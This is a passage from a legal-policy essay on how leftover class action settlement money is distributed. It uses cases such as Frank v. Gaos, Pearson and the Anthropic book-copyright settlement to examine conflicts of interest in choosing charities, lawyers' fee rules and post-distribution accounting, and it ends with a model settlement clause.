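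Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented in the Ninth Circuit's *McCall v. Facebook, Inc.*, arguing that the settlement enriched the wrongdoer and the lawyers at the victims' expense. Six more judges objected when the court refused to rehear the case. One criticism made in dissent was that the foundation had no record of service.

Chief Justice John Roberts (2013), in *Marek v. Lane*, agreed that the Supreme Court should not take the case, because the appeal concerned only the details of one settlement. But he criticised those details, noting that the parties had widened the release to cover people affected after Facebook made its Beacon program opt-in, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers had admitted Facebook could restart the program under another name. He also listed questions that the Court might have to answer one day but has not yet answered, including whether a settlement may create a new charity,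 how to choose an existing one, and what part the judge should play.

The foundation eventually received about $6.7 million. Larry Magid, a technology journalist and one of its directors, invited grant applications in a post on his blog, Larry's World, titled *Digital Trust Foundation seeking proposals regarding online privacy, safety and security*. By then Facebook's chief privacy officer, Erin Egan, had taken over the company's seat. Magid disclosed that ConnectSafely, a charity he helped run, received money from Facebook and would not apply for a grant. So two of the three directors had a financial connection to Facebook, and two votes were enough to approve any grant. The third director was Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy scholar at Berkeley.

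The Digital Trust Foundation later announced nine grants on digital abuse, including a national survey of cyberstalking, help for schools and an online platform for victims. These were worthwhile projects, but none looked at how companies pass on their users' data, which was the complaint in the lawsuit. Other rounds covered privacy education and new privacy technology, so the nine may not be typical. The charter probably mattered more than Facebook's seat on the board, because it directed the money towards protecting personal information "through user control", which favours teaching users over investigating companies.

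### The alma maters in *Frank v. Gaos*

Google users complained that when they clicked on a search result, Google passed their search terms to the website. Google agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Frank v. Gaos*, the lawyers received more than $2 million, outside organisations received more than $5 million, and class members received nothing. Theodore Frank, one of the institute's lawyers, was one of those who objected to the settlement.

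The six recipients were AARP (which represents older Americans), the World Privacy Forum, Carnegie Mellon University, and research centres at Harvard, Stanford and the Chicago-Kent College of Law. The class lawyers who negotiated the deal had studied at Harvard, Stanford and Chicago-Kent, which together were due 47 percent of the gifts, or about $2.5 million. Google had already donated to several of the six. The two sides did not disclose the proposals they had considered or how they chose, according to PREVIEW of United States Supreme Court Cases, an American Bar Association magazine.

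Judge Edward Davila approved the settlement anyway. He found that splitting the money equally would give each person about 4 cents and that the process had been transparent, according to the *Amicus Briefs* page of EPIC, a privacy group. A judge can know who the recipients are and what they plan to do with the money without knowing which organisations lost out, or why. The Ninth Circuit upheld the settlement in 2017, although Judge Clifford Wallace thought the share going to the lawyers' old universities was enough by itself to require further inquiry.

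The Supreme Court took the case but did not decide it. In 2019 it told the lower courts to check whether Google had harmed the plaintiffs enough for them to sue, according to the ABA Journal's *SCOTUS requires standing review of case challenging cy pres awards to groups*. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented. He would have rejected the settlement because, in his view, payments to charities "are not a form of relief to the absent class members".

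The two sides then settled again, for $23 million, and Davila approved the new deal in 2023. This time users could file claims, and the estimated payment was about $7.70 each, nearly 200 times the 4 cents that had supposedly made payments impractical. The estimate was higher mainly because the lawyers expected few users to claim. Davila later approved the location settlement, which paid no users. The risk of false claims was about the same in both cases, since almost anyone could claim to have clicked on a search result or switched off a location setting.

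Frank also argued the appeal for the objectors to the location settlement, and he plans to take that case to the Supreme Court, according to the Daily Journal's *Google privacy settlement objector plans Supreme Court appeal* (2026). If the Court accepts it, the justices could answer some of Roberts's questions.

### What a tie proves

Neither case shows that anyone traded a gift for a favour. The Facebook case shows that a defendant can bargain openly for a say in how the money is spent and that a court may allow it, but not that Facebook's director ever blocked or steered a grant.

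The ties to universities could be a coincidence. If one in ten senior class action lawyers attended Harvard, a team of eight would have a 57 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of including at least one who did. The leading research centres on internet law are at famous universities, so a fair process would often produce such an overlap. Three overlaps in one settlement are harder to explain as coincidence, especially as Chicago-Kent draws fewer students nationally.

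Google's earlier donations are similarly ambiguous, because a technology company that funds privacy research will fund the best-known centres. But even if nobody struck a bargain, a centre that hopes for another grant has a reason to avoid work that would annoy the donor. The class may then be paying for research by people reluctant to criticise the company it sued.

There is little systematic data on who receives these gifts. Redish and his co-authors, whose study Roberts cited, counted about one award a year in federal courts from 1974 to 2000 and about eight a year from 2001 to 2008. Those counts don't show how often recipients had ties to the lawyers or the defendant. The federal courts keep no central list of recipients, and objectors publicise the worst cases.

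A researcher could fill part of this gap. The San Francisco court's guidance asks the parties to report how much each charity received after they have paid out a settlement. The researcher could compare the charities named in those reports with the lawyers' degrees and the defendants' published donations, then do the same for qualified charities that received nothing, to see whether ties are more common among the recipients.

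### Ways to choose and who can steer them

In most American settlements, the two sides propose the recipients and the judge reviews the list. According to the Ninth Circuit, the parties in the location case proposed 21 organisations, with a sum and a spending plan for each, and the final list also had 21. This method is the easiest for class counsel and the defendant to influence, because the judge sees only the organisations they chose. A judge could reduce that influence by asking which organisations they considered, who suggested each one and why they rejected the others.

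Open applications let organisations that the lawyers have never heard of compete, as the cancer centre did in the Lupron case. The Digital Trust Foundation offered $2.2 million for general work on privacy and safety and $1 million for educating young people in a formal competition. Applicants for general funding had until 31 October 2014 to send a letter of interest and until 5 December to send a full proposal. Short deadlines like these favour charities with staff who write grant applications. Whoever writes the call for applications can also decide the result in advance, for example by requiring ten years of research on internet law, which would exclude most new groups.

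An independent panel can judge the applications, but the outcome depends on who appoints its members. The Justice Department made this point about the Google Books settlement, where the Registry's board would have chosen the fiduciary meant to protect missing copyright owners. A judge could avoid the problem by appointing the panel and excluding anyone either side has paid in the past five years.

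Even an independent adviser has to make choices that some class members will resent. In the $1.25 billion settlement with Swiss banks over the assets of Holocaust victims, Judge Edward Korman invited proposals for money likely to go unclaimed. A court-appointed special master, Judah Gribetz, recommended that most of the money for needy survivors go to those in the former Soviet Union. American survivors objected that their share was too small, but an appeals court upheld the plan. Because neither side in the lawsuit had chosen the recipients, the objectors could argue about need rather than favouritism.

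Cost limits the use of panels. A panel that charged $150,000 would use about a third of 1 percent of the $42.64 million in the location case, but its fee would be about 15 times the $9,700 that might be left in the Anthropic fund.

A vote of class members would let the people whose claims produced the money choose the charity, but the missing owners, whose shares the charity would receive, could not take part. With one vote for each claimed book, a few large publishers could decide the result. Bloomsbury alone would have about 3 percent of the votes if it successfully claimed all its titles. With one vote for each claimant, an organised group such as a writers' association could win with 3,000 votes if 5 percent of 100,000 claimants voted. Whoever wrote the ballot would also have a lot of power, because most voters would not know the charities.

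The last method is a draw. The judge would set entry requirements, publish the list of qualified charities and pick one at random in open court. If ten charities qualify for $2 million, the lawyers can promise their preferred charity only a 10 percent chance, worth $200,000 on average, so they have much less to trade for a favour. Whoever writes the entry requirements can still limit which charities qualify. An organisation with several affiliates could also enter more than once, unless each group is limited to one entry.

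A charity could be drawn at random from those that meet the entry requirements. Courts already use draws to stop lawyers from choosing their judge. In the location case, the Ninth Circuit drew Judge Richard Clifton at random to replace Judge Sandra Ikuta after she died, and he wrote the two-to-one opinion in Google's favour. The main drawback is that a draw gives a barely qualified charity the same chance as an excellent one, so it works best when the entry requirements are strict or the sum is small.

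### Recipients fixed by law

A legislature can take the choice away from the lawyers by naming the recipient before any lawsuit begins. Few laws do this. Most give the parties a list of permitted purposes or reserve a share for legal aid charities, which give free help to people who can't afford a lawyer.

| Law | Where leftover money goes | Who still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| California Code of Civil Procedure, section 384 | Projects that help the class or people in a similar position, groups that promote the aims of the law behind the claim, child advocacy, or civil legal aid | The parties propose and the judge approves |
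| Illinois statute of 2008 | At least half to legal aid groups, and the rest to other public-interest bodies if the judge finds good cause | The parties and the judge, within those limits |
| Washington Civil Rule 23(f) | A minimum share, originally a quarter, to the Legal Foundation of Washington | The judge, for anything above the minimum |
| UK competition cases that claimants win at trial | The Access to Justice Foundation, unless the tribunal uses the money for the claimants' legal costs | The foundation, when it makes grants |

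The list of permitted recipients in California's section 384 is so broad that it barely limits the parties. A settlement over photographs could pay a photographers' legal fund, a children's charity or a law clinic, and the lawyers could have personal ties to any of them. Lawyers can also write a settlement so that the section does not apply. In 2006 a state appeals court decided that it did not apply to a settlement between Microsoft and Californian customers, and so let Microsoft keep a third of the unclaimed money.

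The Illinois statute limits eligible organisations to those that have existed for at least three years and whose main purpose is to provide the kind of legal help that the state funds. Several in Chicago alone would qualify, so counsel can still choose among them. Washington's rule leaves counsel no choice over the minimum share, because the same foundation receives it in every case.

The British rule guards most strongly against favouritism in cases that claimants win at trial. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, names the charity by legal order, so neither side can direct the money to a friend. The foundation can gain when few people claim, as it did in the rail fares settlement, but it didn't write the claim form or run the advertising there, so it couldn't keep claims down.

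A fixed recipient rarely suits the particular class. Legal aid, for example, helps poor tenants and workers, but many authors who need advice on a publishing contract earn too much to qualify. Defenders reply that legal aid is always somewhat relevant because every class action concerns access to the courts, but that reasoning would justify the same gift in any lawsuit, which is what the Ninth Circuit disliked about the AOL gifts. Those who lobby for a fixed rule also have the most influence over it, and lawyers' associations have obvious reasons to support legal aid.

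These state rules probably don't bind a federal court in a copyright case. Illinois and Washington wrote theirs for judgments in their own courts, while Rule 23 governs a federal settlement and the copyright claim comes from federal law. It is less clear whether state rules bind a federal court hearing a state-law claim. Federal courts then apply the state's substantive law but their own procedure, and people disagree about whether a rule on leftover money is substantive or procedural. Federal judges in California have sometimes looked to section 384 in such cases.

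The Fifth Circuit's 2011 decision on the Texas oil money does not settle the matter, because it enforced a state law that protected named people's right to their own property. A rule that sends money to a legal aid foundation gives the missing owners no such right.

### Candidates for the Anthropic money

Neither the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* nor the final approval order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California names a charity. Class Counsel need not suggest one until the extra rounds of payments end. That is unlikely before 2028, because some missing co-owners' shares will not be distributed until January of that year. Lieff Cabraser, one of the two firms that will suggest a charity, also represented the class in the location case, so it has recent experience proposing recipients.

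Authors' associations are the most obvious candidates, but they are also the most awkward. The Authors Guild, the Science Fiction Writers of America and the Authors' Registry supplied contact details for the notice campaign. They know the authors and have a record of helping them. But an association that expects to receive leftover money gains when owners fail to claim, so it has less reason to help find them. The Guild did not appear to act on that incentive, since it campaigned hard to remind authors of the deadline.

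Fortune's *We'll see if I can hold my nose and approve it* (2025) reported that Judge Alsup complained of "hangers on in the shadows" at the first hearing, on 8 September 2025. He suspected that the Guild and the Association of American Publishers were working behind the scenes in ways that could pressure authors into accepting the deal. The Guild replied that it was "confused" by the concern and had been fully transparent. Maria Pallante, who leads the publishers' association, said that the judge did not understand how publishing works. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Judge Blasts $1.5 Billion AI Copyright Settlement* reported that the judge also criticised class counsel for enlisting an "army" of lawyers, including some from the two associations.

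He specifically feared a private agreement that would force authors to accept a lower percentage than their contracts gave them. Class counsel explained that they wanted a simple claim form based on common contract terms. They told the court that the Guild, the publishers' association and a group for textbook authors had received no compensation and would receive none. The final claim form did not impose a split. In October, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) recorded that counsel had adequately addressed the concern about side deals for that stage.

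The concern about favouritism returned in December 2025, when three law firms that Alsup had never appointed asked for $75 million from the fund. One had worked with authors' groups and two with publishers. Days before he left the bench, Alsup wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (2025) that he saw "a genuine danger" that class counsel had promised the firms large sums for using their influence. Anthropic could cancel the settlement if owners withdrew too many books, so class counsel had reason to value anyone who could persuade owners to stay in. Alsup did not find that there was such a bargain, and he admitted that he had not fully examined the firms' past payments and conflicts. His successor found no sign of fraud or collusion when she approved the settlement.

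None of this concerned leftover money, but a gift to one of the associations would raise the same suspicion, because it could look like a delayed reward for supporting the deal. It would also fit badly with class counsel's assurance that the groups would receive no compensation. The 2009 Google Books agreement avoided the problem by barring gifts to the Guild and the publishers' association. The Anthropic parties should likewise bar gifts to every organisation that helped to design the claims process or find owners. Authors would lose little, because a few thousand dollars would make no difference to a national association.

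Literacy charities had no part in the negotiations, but publishers' executives often sit on their boards, and publishers give them books and money. Suppose a large publisher gives $100,000 a year to a literacy group, and class counsel propose that group after consulting the publisher. The leftover money would go to the publisher's favourite cause, and the publisher might then reduce its own donation. Counsel would need to ask about a charity's ties to large class members as well as to Anthropic.

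AI companies fund much of the university research on AI and copyright, so even a centre that seems ideal presents the same difficulty as in the Google search case. Donations can include computing credits or free access to a model, which may not appear in a list of cash gifts. Funding from Anthropic's competitors also matters, because other AI companies may have copied books by many authors in the class. A centre that OpenAI or Meta supports could be reluctant to help those authors.

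The last group of candidates has no organisation representing it. About 6.5 million of the books that Anthropic downloaded are not on the Works List. Their owners can still sue, but those who did not register in time usually can't seek statutory damages, so few will find a lawsuit worthwhile. Sharing $9,700 among those books would give each about a seventh of a cent, and even the $91 million from the unclaimed books would come to about $14 each.

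A charity could do more for these authors by helping them register their books. $9,700 would pay the $65 fee for about 149 books. Some class members would also benefit, since an author with one listed book may have written others that nobody registered. The Ninth Circuit might still object that most of the money would help people outside the class. California's section 384 is less strict, because it allows projects for people in a similar position to class members.

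For a sum this small, the cheapest fair method is a random draw. Class Counsel and Anthropic could agree on a pool of perhaps ten charities that meet the legal test for a match and have no close ties to either side, and the judge could draw one. The existing agreement would allow this. The two sides could publish the pool now, while nobody knows which charity will win.

A settlement over billions of images could have hundreds of millions of dollars left over, and it would be reckless to award that much by a single random draw. An open competition, decided by a panel that the judge appoints, would be worth its cost, and several recipients could share the money.

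### What the lawyers should disclose

Several rules already require some disclosure. Under the San Francisco court's guidance, the parties should identify any relationship that they or their lawyers have with a proposed charity, but the guidance doesn't define "relationship". Section 382.4 of the California code requires lawyers in state class actions to report a connection that could reasonably look improper. In both cases, the lawyers decide which connections they need to disclose.

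The American Law Institute's commentary on section 3.07 advises against a gift if the charity's earlier affiliation with the judge or a party raises serious doubt about whether it was chosen on merit. The Ninth Circuit adopted a similar approach in the Google search case, telling judges to consider how recent and significant the relationship is, how the parties chose the charity, and how good the charity is.

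Courts already ask more of the people who settle disputes between claimants than of the charities that receive leftover money. Before Theodore Cheng became special master in the Anthropic case, the court reviewed his statement that he had no conflicts of interest. Charities could make a similar statement. They know their own donors and directors better than the lawyers do, and they would share responsibility if the statement were false.

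Disclosure should come early enough for class members to object, and the administrator should post it on the settlement website. A current board seat or job should disqualify the charity, because the person has a continuing duty to it or depends on it for income. An old degree should not, but a lawyer without that tie should confirm the choice. The defendant, its lawyers, class counsel and the charity should each sign a statement covering the past five years, except where the list sets no time limit:

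- **Gifts:** money, sponsorship, computing credits and free products that the charity received or expects from the defendant, its executives, their family foundations, the law firms or large class members, with dates and amounts.
- **Board seats:** any position as director, trustee or adviser that these people or their close relatives hold or have held at the charity.
- **Employment:** any salary, consulting fee, fellowship or research grant that the charity has paid them, and any job offer under discussion.
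- **Alma maters:** any degree, teaching post or fundraising role at the recipient or its parent university, at any time, for each lawyer who negotiated the settlement and for the judge.
- **Earlier settlements:** any money the charity received from settlements that the same lawyers negotiated, at any time.
- **Work on this settlement:** any help with notices, contact details, claim forms or statements of support, and any payment for it.
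- **The choice itself:** who first suggested the charity, which others the parties considered, and why they rejected them.

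## Setting fees, checking the accounts and comparing the designs

Even lawyers with no tie to a charity may have no financial reason to prefer paying copyright owners over a charity. American judges usually set class counsel's fee in one of two ways. Under the percentage method, the lawyers receive a share of the settlement, often about 25 percent. Under the lodestar method, the judge multiplies the hours the lawyers worked by a reasonable hourly rate and can then raise or lower the result with a multiplier.

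Suppose a fund holds $100 million and the lawyers take 25 percent of the whole. They earn $25 million whether owners collect the other $75 million or collect only $5 million and a charity gets $70 million. Another month spent looking for owners would take the lawyers time without raising their fee. The lodestar method would pay them for that month, but the amount would be the same whether they found a thousand owners or none.

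In its 1980 Boeing decision, the Supreme Court allowed judges to base lawyers' fees on the whole fund. In 2007 the Second Circuit required judges to start from the whole fund, because the lawyers' work had created all of it, but let them then lower the percentage. In two later appeals, courts examined more closely how much of the money reached the class.

### The baby products settlement

Parents sued Toys "R" Us, Babies "R" Us and several manufacturers over an alleged scheme to keep baby product prices high. The companies paid $35.5 million to settle. Class counsel asked for a third of that, $11.8 million, plus $2.2 million in expenses. A parent with proof of purchase could claim 20 percent of the price, or up to three times that if the fund had enough money. A parent without proof could claim $5.

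Some of the products cost $300, so a parent could have lost more than $50 to the overcharge. But few people keep receipts for baby products, and most claimants asked for the $5. The trial judge estimated that the class would receive at most $8.1 million. The claims deadline had passed by the time she approved the settlement, but the lawyers had not told her that claims came to only about $3 million. The remaining money, about $15.5 million after administration costs, would have gone to charity.

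Judge Ambro (2013), writing for the Third Circuit in *In Re Baby Products Antitrust Litigation*, overturned the settlement's approval. He told trial judges to measure how much the class receives directly by considering the number of payments relative to the size of the class, the size of the payments relative to people's losses, and how hard it was to claim. He said gifts to charity should generally be a small part of a settlement. He did not go as far as section 3.07 of the American Law Institute's principles, because he left room for a gift even where another payment to the class was feasible.

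He thought class counsel should care whether the money goes to their clients or to a charity, and he let judges cut the fees of lawyers who had not put the class first. He refused to make the cut automatic because people often ignore a settlement when their losses are tiny, which isn't the lawyers' fault, and because an automatic cut could discourage lawsuits that deter wrongdoing. He also suggested that a judge could withhold most or all of the fee until the administrator had paid the class.

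After the case went back to the trial judge, the parties used Babies "R" Us's purchase records to identify more than 1.1 million buyers, who would receive cheques without filing anything. Brody (2015), in *McDonough v. Toys "R" Us, Inc*, approved payments on 1,188,456 claims, worth $17.45 million, or about $14.70 each. The parties could presumably have used the same records the first time, but the lawyers' fee had not depended on it.

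Brody cut the fee to $11.09 million because counsel had obtained this result only "on the second try". The class received almost six times as much as under the first version, and the lawyers received 6 percent less than the amount they had requested each time. That is a mild penalty, but the fee was still far below the $31.8 million the work would have cost at the lawyers' normal rates. Lawyers in that position have a different reason to accept a poor deal, which is to stop losing money on the case.

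The second version dropped the charity and returned the value of uncashed cheques to the companies. This reversion was less dangerous than in a claims-made settlement because most buyers didn't have to file a claim, so the companies had little opportunity to discourage claims.

### The glucosamine settlement

The *Pearson* settlement concerned glucosamine pills, a joint-pain supplement whose makers had allegedly exaggerated its benefits. About 12 million people had bought the pills, and the 30,245 who filed claims received $865,284 in total. An orthopaedic research foundation was to receive $1.13 million and class counsel $1.93 million. Notices and administration cost another $1.5 million.

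The trial judge thought the fee modest because it was 9.6 percent of a settlement worth $20.2 million. He had reached that value by assuming that all 4.72 million people who were sent a postcard would claim $3 each, and by adding the cost of the notices and $4.5 million for the lawyers themselves. Judge Posner (2014), in *Nick Pearson v. NBTY, Inc*, reversed the approval for the Seventh Circuit. He compared the fee with the total that went to the lawyers and the class together:

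fee ÷ (fee + payments to class members)

By that measure the lawyers were getting 69 percent. Posner proposed a presumption that the fee should not exceed a third, or at most half, of the combined sum. With $865,284 going to the class, the limit on the fee would have been between about $433,000 and $865,000.

Posner's reasoning explains how a settlement with few claims can fund a high fee. The company cares about its total bill, not who receives the money. If a difficult claim form saves it $1 million, it can offer the lawyers some of that saving to accept the form. To claim as little as $3 a bottle, the pill buyers had to list receipts or similar records and sign under penalty of perjury. He inferred that the company wanted few claims and the lawyers had no incentive to object.

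He also said the company could have posted $3 cheques to all 4.72 million people. That would have cost $14.2 million before postage, far more than the $5.63 million the company was paying, so it might have refused to settle on those terms. His point about the claim form is stronger, because a simpler form would have cost very little. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyer Theodore Frank led the objectors, a new settlement in 2016 gave the class over $3 million more.

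The table applies Posner's ratio to these settlements and to the Anthropic fund.

| Settlement | Class members | Charity | Lawyers' fee | Posner's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby products, first version | $3.0 million | $15.5 million | $11.8 million | 80 percent |
| Baby products, second version | $17.5 million | None | $11.1 million | 39 percent |
| Glucosamine | $0.9 million | $1.1 million | $1.9 million | 69 percent |
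| Anthropic books | About $1,410 million | None so far | $101.6 million | 7 percent |

Posner's ratio shows when money goes to a charity or back to the defendant, but it doesn't show how many owners are missing when a fund redistributes unclaimed money to the known owners. The Anthropic ratio would be 7 percent even if owners had claimed only one book in ten, because the known owners would still have received all the money. Class counsel in such a case have a good reason to avoid charities, but no financial reason to find the owners of the last 32,729 books. To help missing owners, a fee rule has to count works or people as well as dollars.

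### The fee in the Anthropic settlement

The settlement agreement let Class Counsel ask for up to 25 percent of the fund, or $375 million. They first asked for $300 million and then reduced the request to $187.5 million. Judge Martínez-Olguín awarded $101,561,111, a little under 6.8 percent of the fund.

She chose the lodestar method because a percentage of so large a fund would have given the lawyers a windfall. They had worked about 22,500 hours and expected to work another 11,900, which came to $27,082,963 at their rates of $550 to $2,250 an hour. They requested 6.92 times that amount, and she awarded 3.75 times, or roughly $2,950 for each hour. The difference comes to about $191 for each claimed book, nearly as much as each one gained from all the unclaimed books.

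The judge's fee award rewards the lawyers for a large settlement, but the claims rate had little to do with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained the benefit to the class by citing the size of the fund, the payment of about $3,000 a book and the destruction of the pirated files. The judge discussed the 91.3 percent claims rate elsewhere, as a reason to approve the settlement. By this reasoning, the lawyers could have earned the same fee with far fewer claims.

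The timing of the fee gives the lawyers some reason to make sure class members are paid. Counsel had promised Judge Alsup that they would take their fee as money left the fund for class members, not as Anthropic paid it in. They were due 70 percent of the fee with the first payments to owners, because Anthropic had by then paid 70 percent of the $1.5 billion. But owners whose books are in dispute are still waiting for their money, while the lawyers' share for those books was not delayed.

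The judge withheld 10 percent of the fee, about $10.2 million, until the final accounting. If the lawyers work fewer hours than they forecast, she can keep back some or all of it. This protects owners from paying for work that nobody did. But the lawyers can collect the full amount by working the forecast hours and filing the report, no matter how many owners are still missing. Their forecast also stops in February 2027, eleven months before missing co-owners' shares pass to the owners who filed.

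Total legal fees may still rise. The three firms that Alsup refused to pay have appealed, according to Class Counsel. Because the appeals concern only fees, they did not delay payments to owners. If the firms won the full $75 million they originally sought, and the money came from the fund, it would cost about $167 per claimed book.

### What the final accounting should show

In 2018 the San Francisco court became the first federal district court to make parties publish what happened to the money after a class settlement, according to Ballard Spahr's *CA federal court becomes first to require class claims rate data* (2018). The parties must file an accounting within 21 days of paying out the money and post it on the settlement website. In the Anthropic case, the parties can ask for more time.

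The *Post-Distribution Accounting Form* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the standard four-page form. The parties enter the size of the fund, the number of notices delivered and claims filed, the average, median, largest and smallest payments, and the number and value of uncashed cheques. They also report administration costs, the lawyers' fee and final hours-based total, any problems with fraud, and the amount each charity received. They tick a box to mark the accounting as interim or final. The figures for leftover money in an interim accounting may still change because some of the fund has not yet been paid out.

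The form's standard entries don't show what became of missing owners. Its claims rate divides claim forms by delivered notices, and the form has no line for the share of works claimed. On the March figures, the claims rate for the Anthropic settlement would have been about 20 percent, although claims covered 55 percent of the books.

The average payment can also be misleading. If 100,000 claimants shared $1.41 billion, the average would be $14,100, but an author with a half share in one book would receive about $1,568. The median is a better guide to what an ordinary writer received.

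Unspent reserves are the easiest money to overlook, because the form has no separate line for them. Class Counsel's September calculation for the first round shows where they sit:

| First round | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected balance in mid-November | $1,083.0 million |
| Lawyers' fee, paid at once | $64.0 million |
| Lawyers' fee, withheld until the accounting | $7.1 million |
| Litigation expenses and awards to the named plaintiffs | $2.7 million |
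| Reserve for future costs | $18.2 million |
| Left for owners | $991.0 million |

The administrator's work should take about $15 million of the $18.2 million reserve. If nothing else were charged to the reserve, $3.2 million would remain, or about $7 for each claimed book. Class Counsel need the judge's approval before they spend any of the reserve, and each request must itemise and justify the costs. Subtracting the total of the approved requests from $18.2 million gives the amount that should have gone to owners.

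The same subtraction works for the whole fund. A reader can add Anthropic's payments and the interest, which Class Counsel expected to reach $33 million by mid-November, then subtract every payment the accounting lists. Any gap could come from an unspent reserve, a disputed book or a failed electronic transfer. The form has lines for uncashed cheques but none for the value of failed transfers or for money that passed from a missing co-owner to the one who filed. The parties could report all of these amounts in the box for notes, and the judge could order them to.

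She has already made a useful addition by ordering the parties to describe any serious or repeated complaints from class members since final approval and explain how they dealt with them. Publishers' mistaken claims to authors' shares clearly belong in that description.

The accounting may arrive too late to change much. The court's guidance lets a judge hold a hearing about it, but the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog, noted that the guidance doesn't explain how the hearing could affect a settlement the judge has already approved. In the Anthropic case, the judge at least controls $10.2 million in fees. That control would be more useful if an interim accounting came out before January 2028, while the missing co-owners' shares were still in the account.

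### One fund under every design

A hypothetical settlement makes the designs easier to compare. An AI company pays $300 million for 1 million works. The lawyers take 25 percent, or $75 million, and there are no other costs. The remaining $225 million, divided equally, is $225 per work. Owners claim 200,000 works, so they receive $45 million and $180 million is left over.

With immediate redistribution, the owners of the 200,000 claimed works divide the $225 million and get $1,125 per work. With reversion, a gift to charity or escheat, they get $225 per work, and the remaining $180 million goes elsewhere.

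In the holding design, the administrator pays the first $225 on each claimed work and keeps the $180 million while a searcher looks for the other owners. Suppose the search costs $9 million and finds the owners of 100,000 more works. Paying them $225 per work takes another $22.5 million, which leaves $148.5 million. Dividing that among all 300,000 works adds $495 to each, for a total of $720 per work.

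| Design | Each work claimed on time | Missing owners | Other recipients | Posner's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate redistribution | $1,125 | Nothing | None | 25 percent |
| Hold, search, then share | $720 | $72 million, for 100,000 works | $9 million to the searcher | 26 percent |
| Escheat | $225 | $225 a work if they ever apply | A government holds up to $180 million | 62.5 percent at first |
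| Charity | $225 | No payment | $180 million to the charity | 62.5 percent |
| Reversion | $225 | No payment | $180 million to the company | 62.5 percent |

A fee based on the whole fund is $75 million in every row. Under Posner's presumption, lawyers who agreed to give the leftover money to charity or refund it could expect no more than the $45 million the class would have received. They would therefore have a strong reason to insist on redistribution, but no reason to pay for a search, which slightly worsens the ratio of their fee to the class's recovery.

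Owners who claimed on time always do best with immediate redistribution. The search reduces their payments by $81 million, of which $72 million goes to owners who would otherwise have received nothing. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how many owners it finds. The next table keeps the cost of the search at $9 million.

| Works found | Payment for each work | Paid to the owners found | Cost to owners who claimed on time |
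|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $720 | $72.0 million | $81.0 million |
| 40,000 | $900 | $36.0 million | $45.0 million |
| 8,700 | $1,035 | $9.0 million | $18.0 million |
| 1,000 | $1,075 | $1.1 million | $10.1 million |
| None | $1,080 | Nothing | $9.0 million |

If the search finds the owners of about 8,700 works, or 1.1 percent of those missing, those owners receive as much as the search cost. This test favors the search, because most of the $1,035 they receive per work is their share of what other missing owners left behind. Counting only the $225 per work that was theirs from the start, the search has to find the owners of 40,000 works, or 5 percent, to cover its cost. Below that, immediate redistribution is better unless the administrator can search more cheaply.

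A poor search could also make escheat the better option for missing owners. If they eventually collected 5 percent of the money from a government, they would receive $9 million, about as much as from a search that found 8,700 works and much more than from one that found only 1,000. But delivering that $9 million through escheat would cost the owners who claimed on time $900 a work, while even a search that found nobody would cost them only $45 a work.

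Before committing the whole $9 million, the administrator could search for the owners of a random tenth of the unclaimed works. At the same price per work, this trial would cost $900,000, or $4.50 for each claimed work, and it would show whether the rest of the search was likely to pay for itself.

### A model clause

The wording below is for a fixed fund with a list of works, and an agreement would also need definitions and dates. The reasons use the figures from the made-up settlement.

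| Wording | Reason |
|---|---|
| No money will return to the Defendant or its insurers. | With a refund, the company would save $225 for every work whose owner failed to claim. |
| The Administrator will pay each claimed work an equal share at once and hold the other shares for two years. | Known owners wait only for the extra money, and heirs get time to sort out an estate. |
| The Administrator will publish the unclaimed titles. The Court will appoint a searcher who has no share in the fund. | A relative or agent may recognise a title. A searcher who can't inherit the money has no reason to fail. |
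| The searcher will try one unclaimed work in ten, and will continue only if the owners found are due more than the trial cost. | A failed trial costs $900,000, a full failed search $9 million. |
| A missing co-owner's share will go, after two years, to the unclaimed property office for their last known address. It will go to the other owner only if a contract says so. | A publisher gains nothing by losing touch with an author, and the author's heirs can still collect. |
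| All other leftover money, including unspent reserves, will go to the owners already paid, in one final payment. | One round costs less than several and leaves fewer cheques worth less than their postage. |
| Any sum too small to send will go to a charity that the Court chooses, with its ties to the parties published first. | Nobody can steer the gift quietly. |
| The Court will hold back a fifth of Class Counsel's fee. It will release that part according to the share of works for which the Administrator has paid every known owner. | The lawyers earn more when missing owners receive money, and not merely when somebody does. |
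| The final accounting will show where every dollar went, including failed transfers and shares that moved between co-owners. | Class members can check the sums without access to the administrator's records. |

The lawyers would probably resist the fee rule most. In the example, it holds back $15 million. With 200,000 works paid in full, the lawyers would get $3 million of that and owners would get the rest. Finding another 100,000 works would earn the lawyers $1.5 million, or $15 each. Ambro's worry applies here, because turnout among photographers or bloggers might be low whatever the lawyers did, and some firms would stop bringing such cases. A judge could address this by releasing more of the money where counsel had kept the claim form simple and paid for good notice. The rule would cost diligent lawyers little in a case like Anthropic's. At a 93 percent claims rate, Class Counsel would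 have lost about $1.4 million of their $101.6 million, plus something for claimed books with a missing co-owner.

Known owners may object to the two-year wait, since most of their money would come at the end of it. They would be right if the trial search had found almost nobody. In that case, the judge could end the wait early for unclaimed works, once the list of titles had been public for a few months, and keep holding only the shares of missing co-owners.
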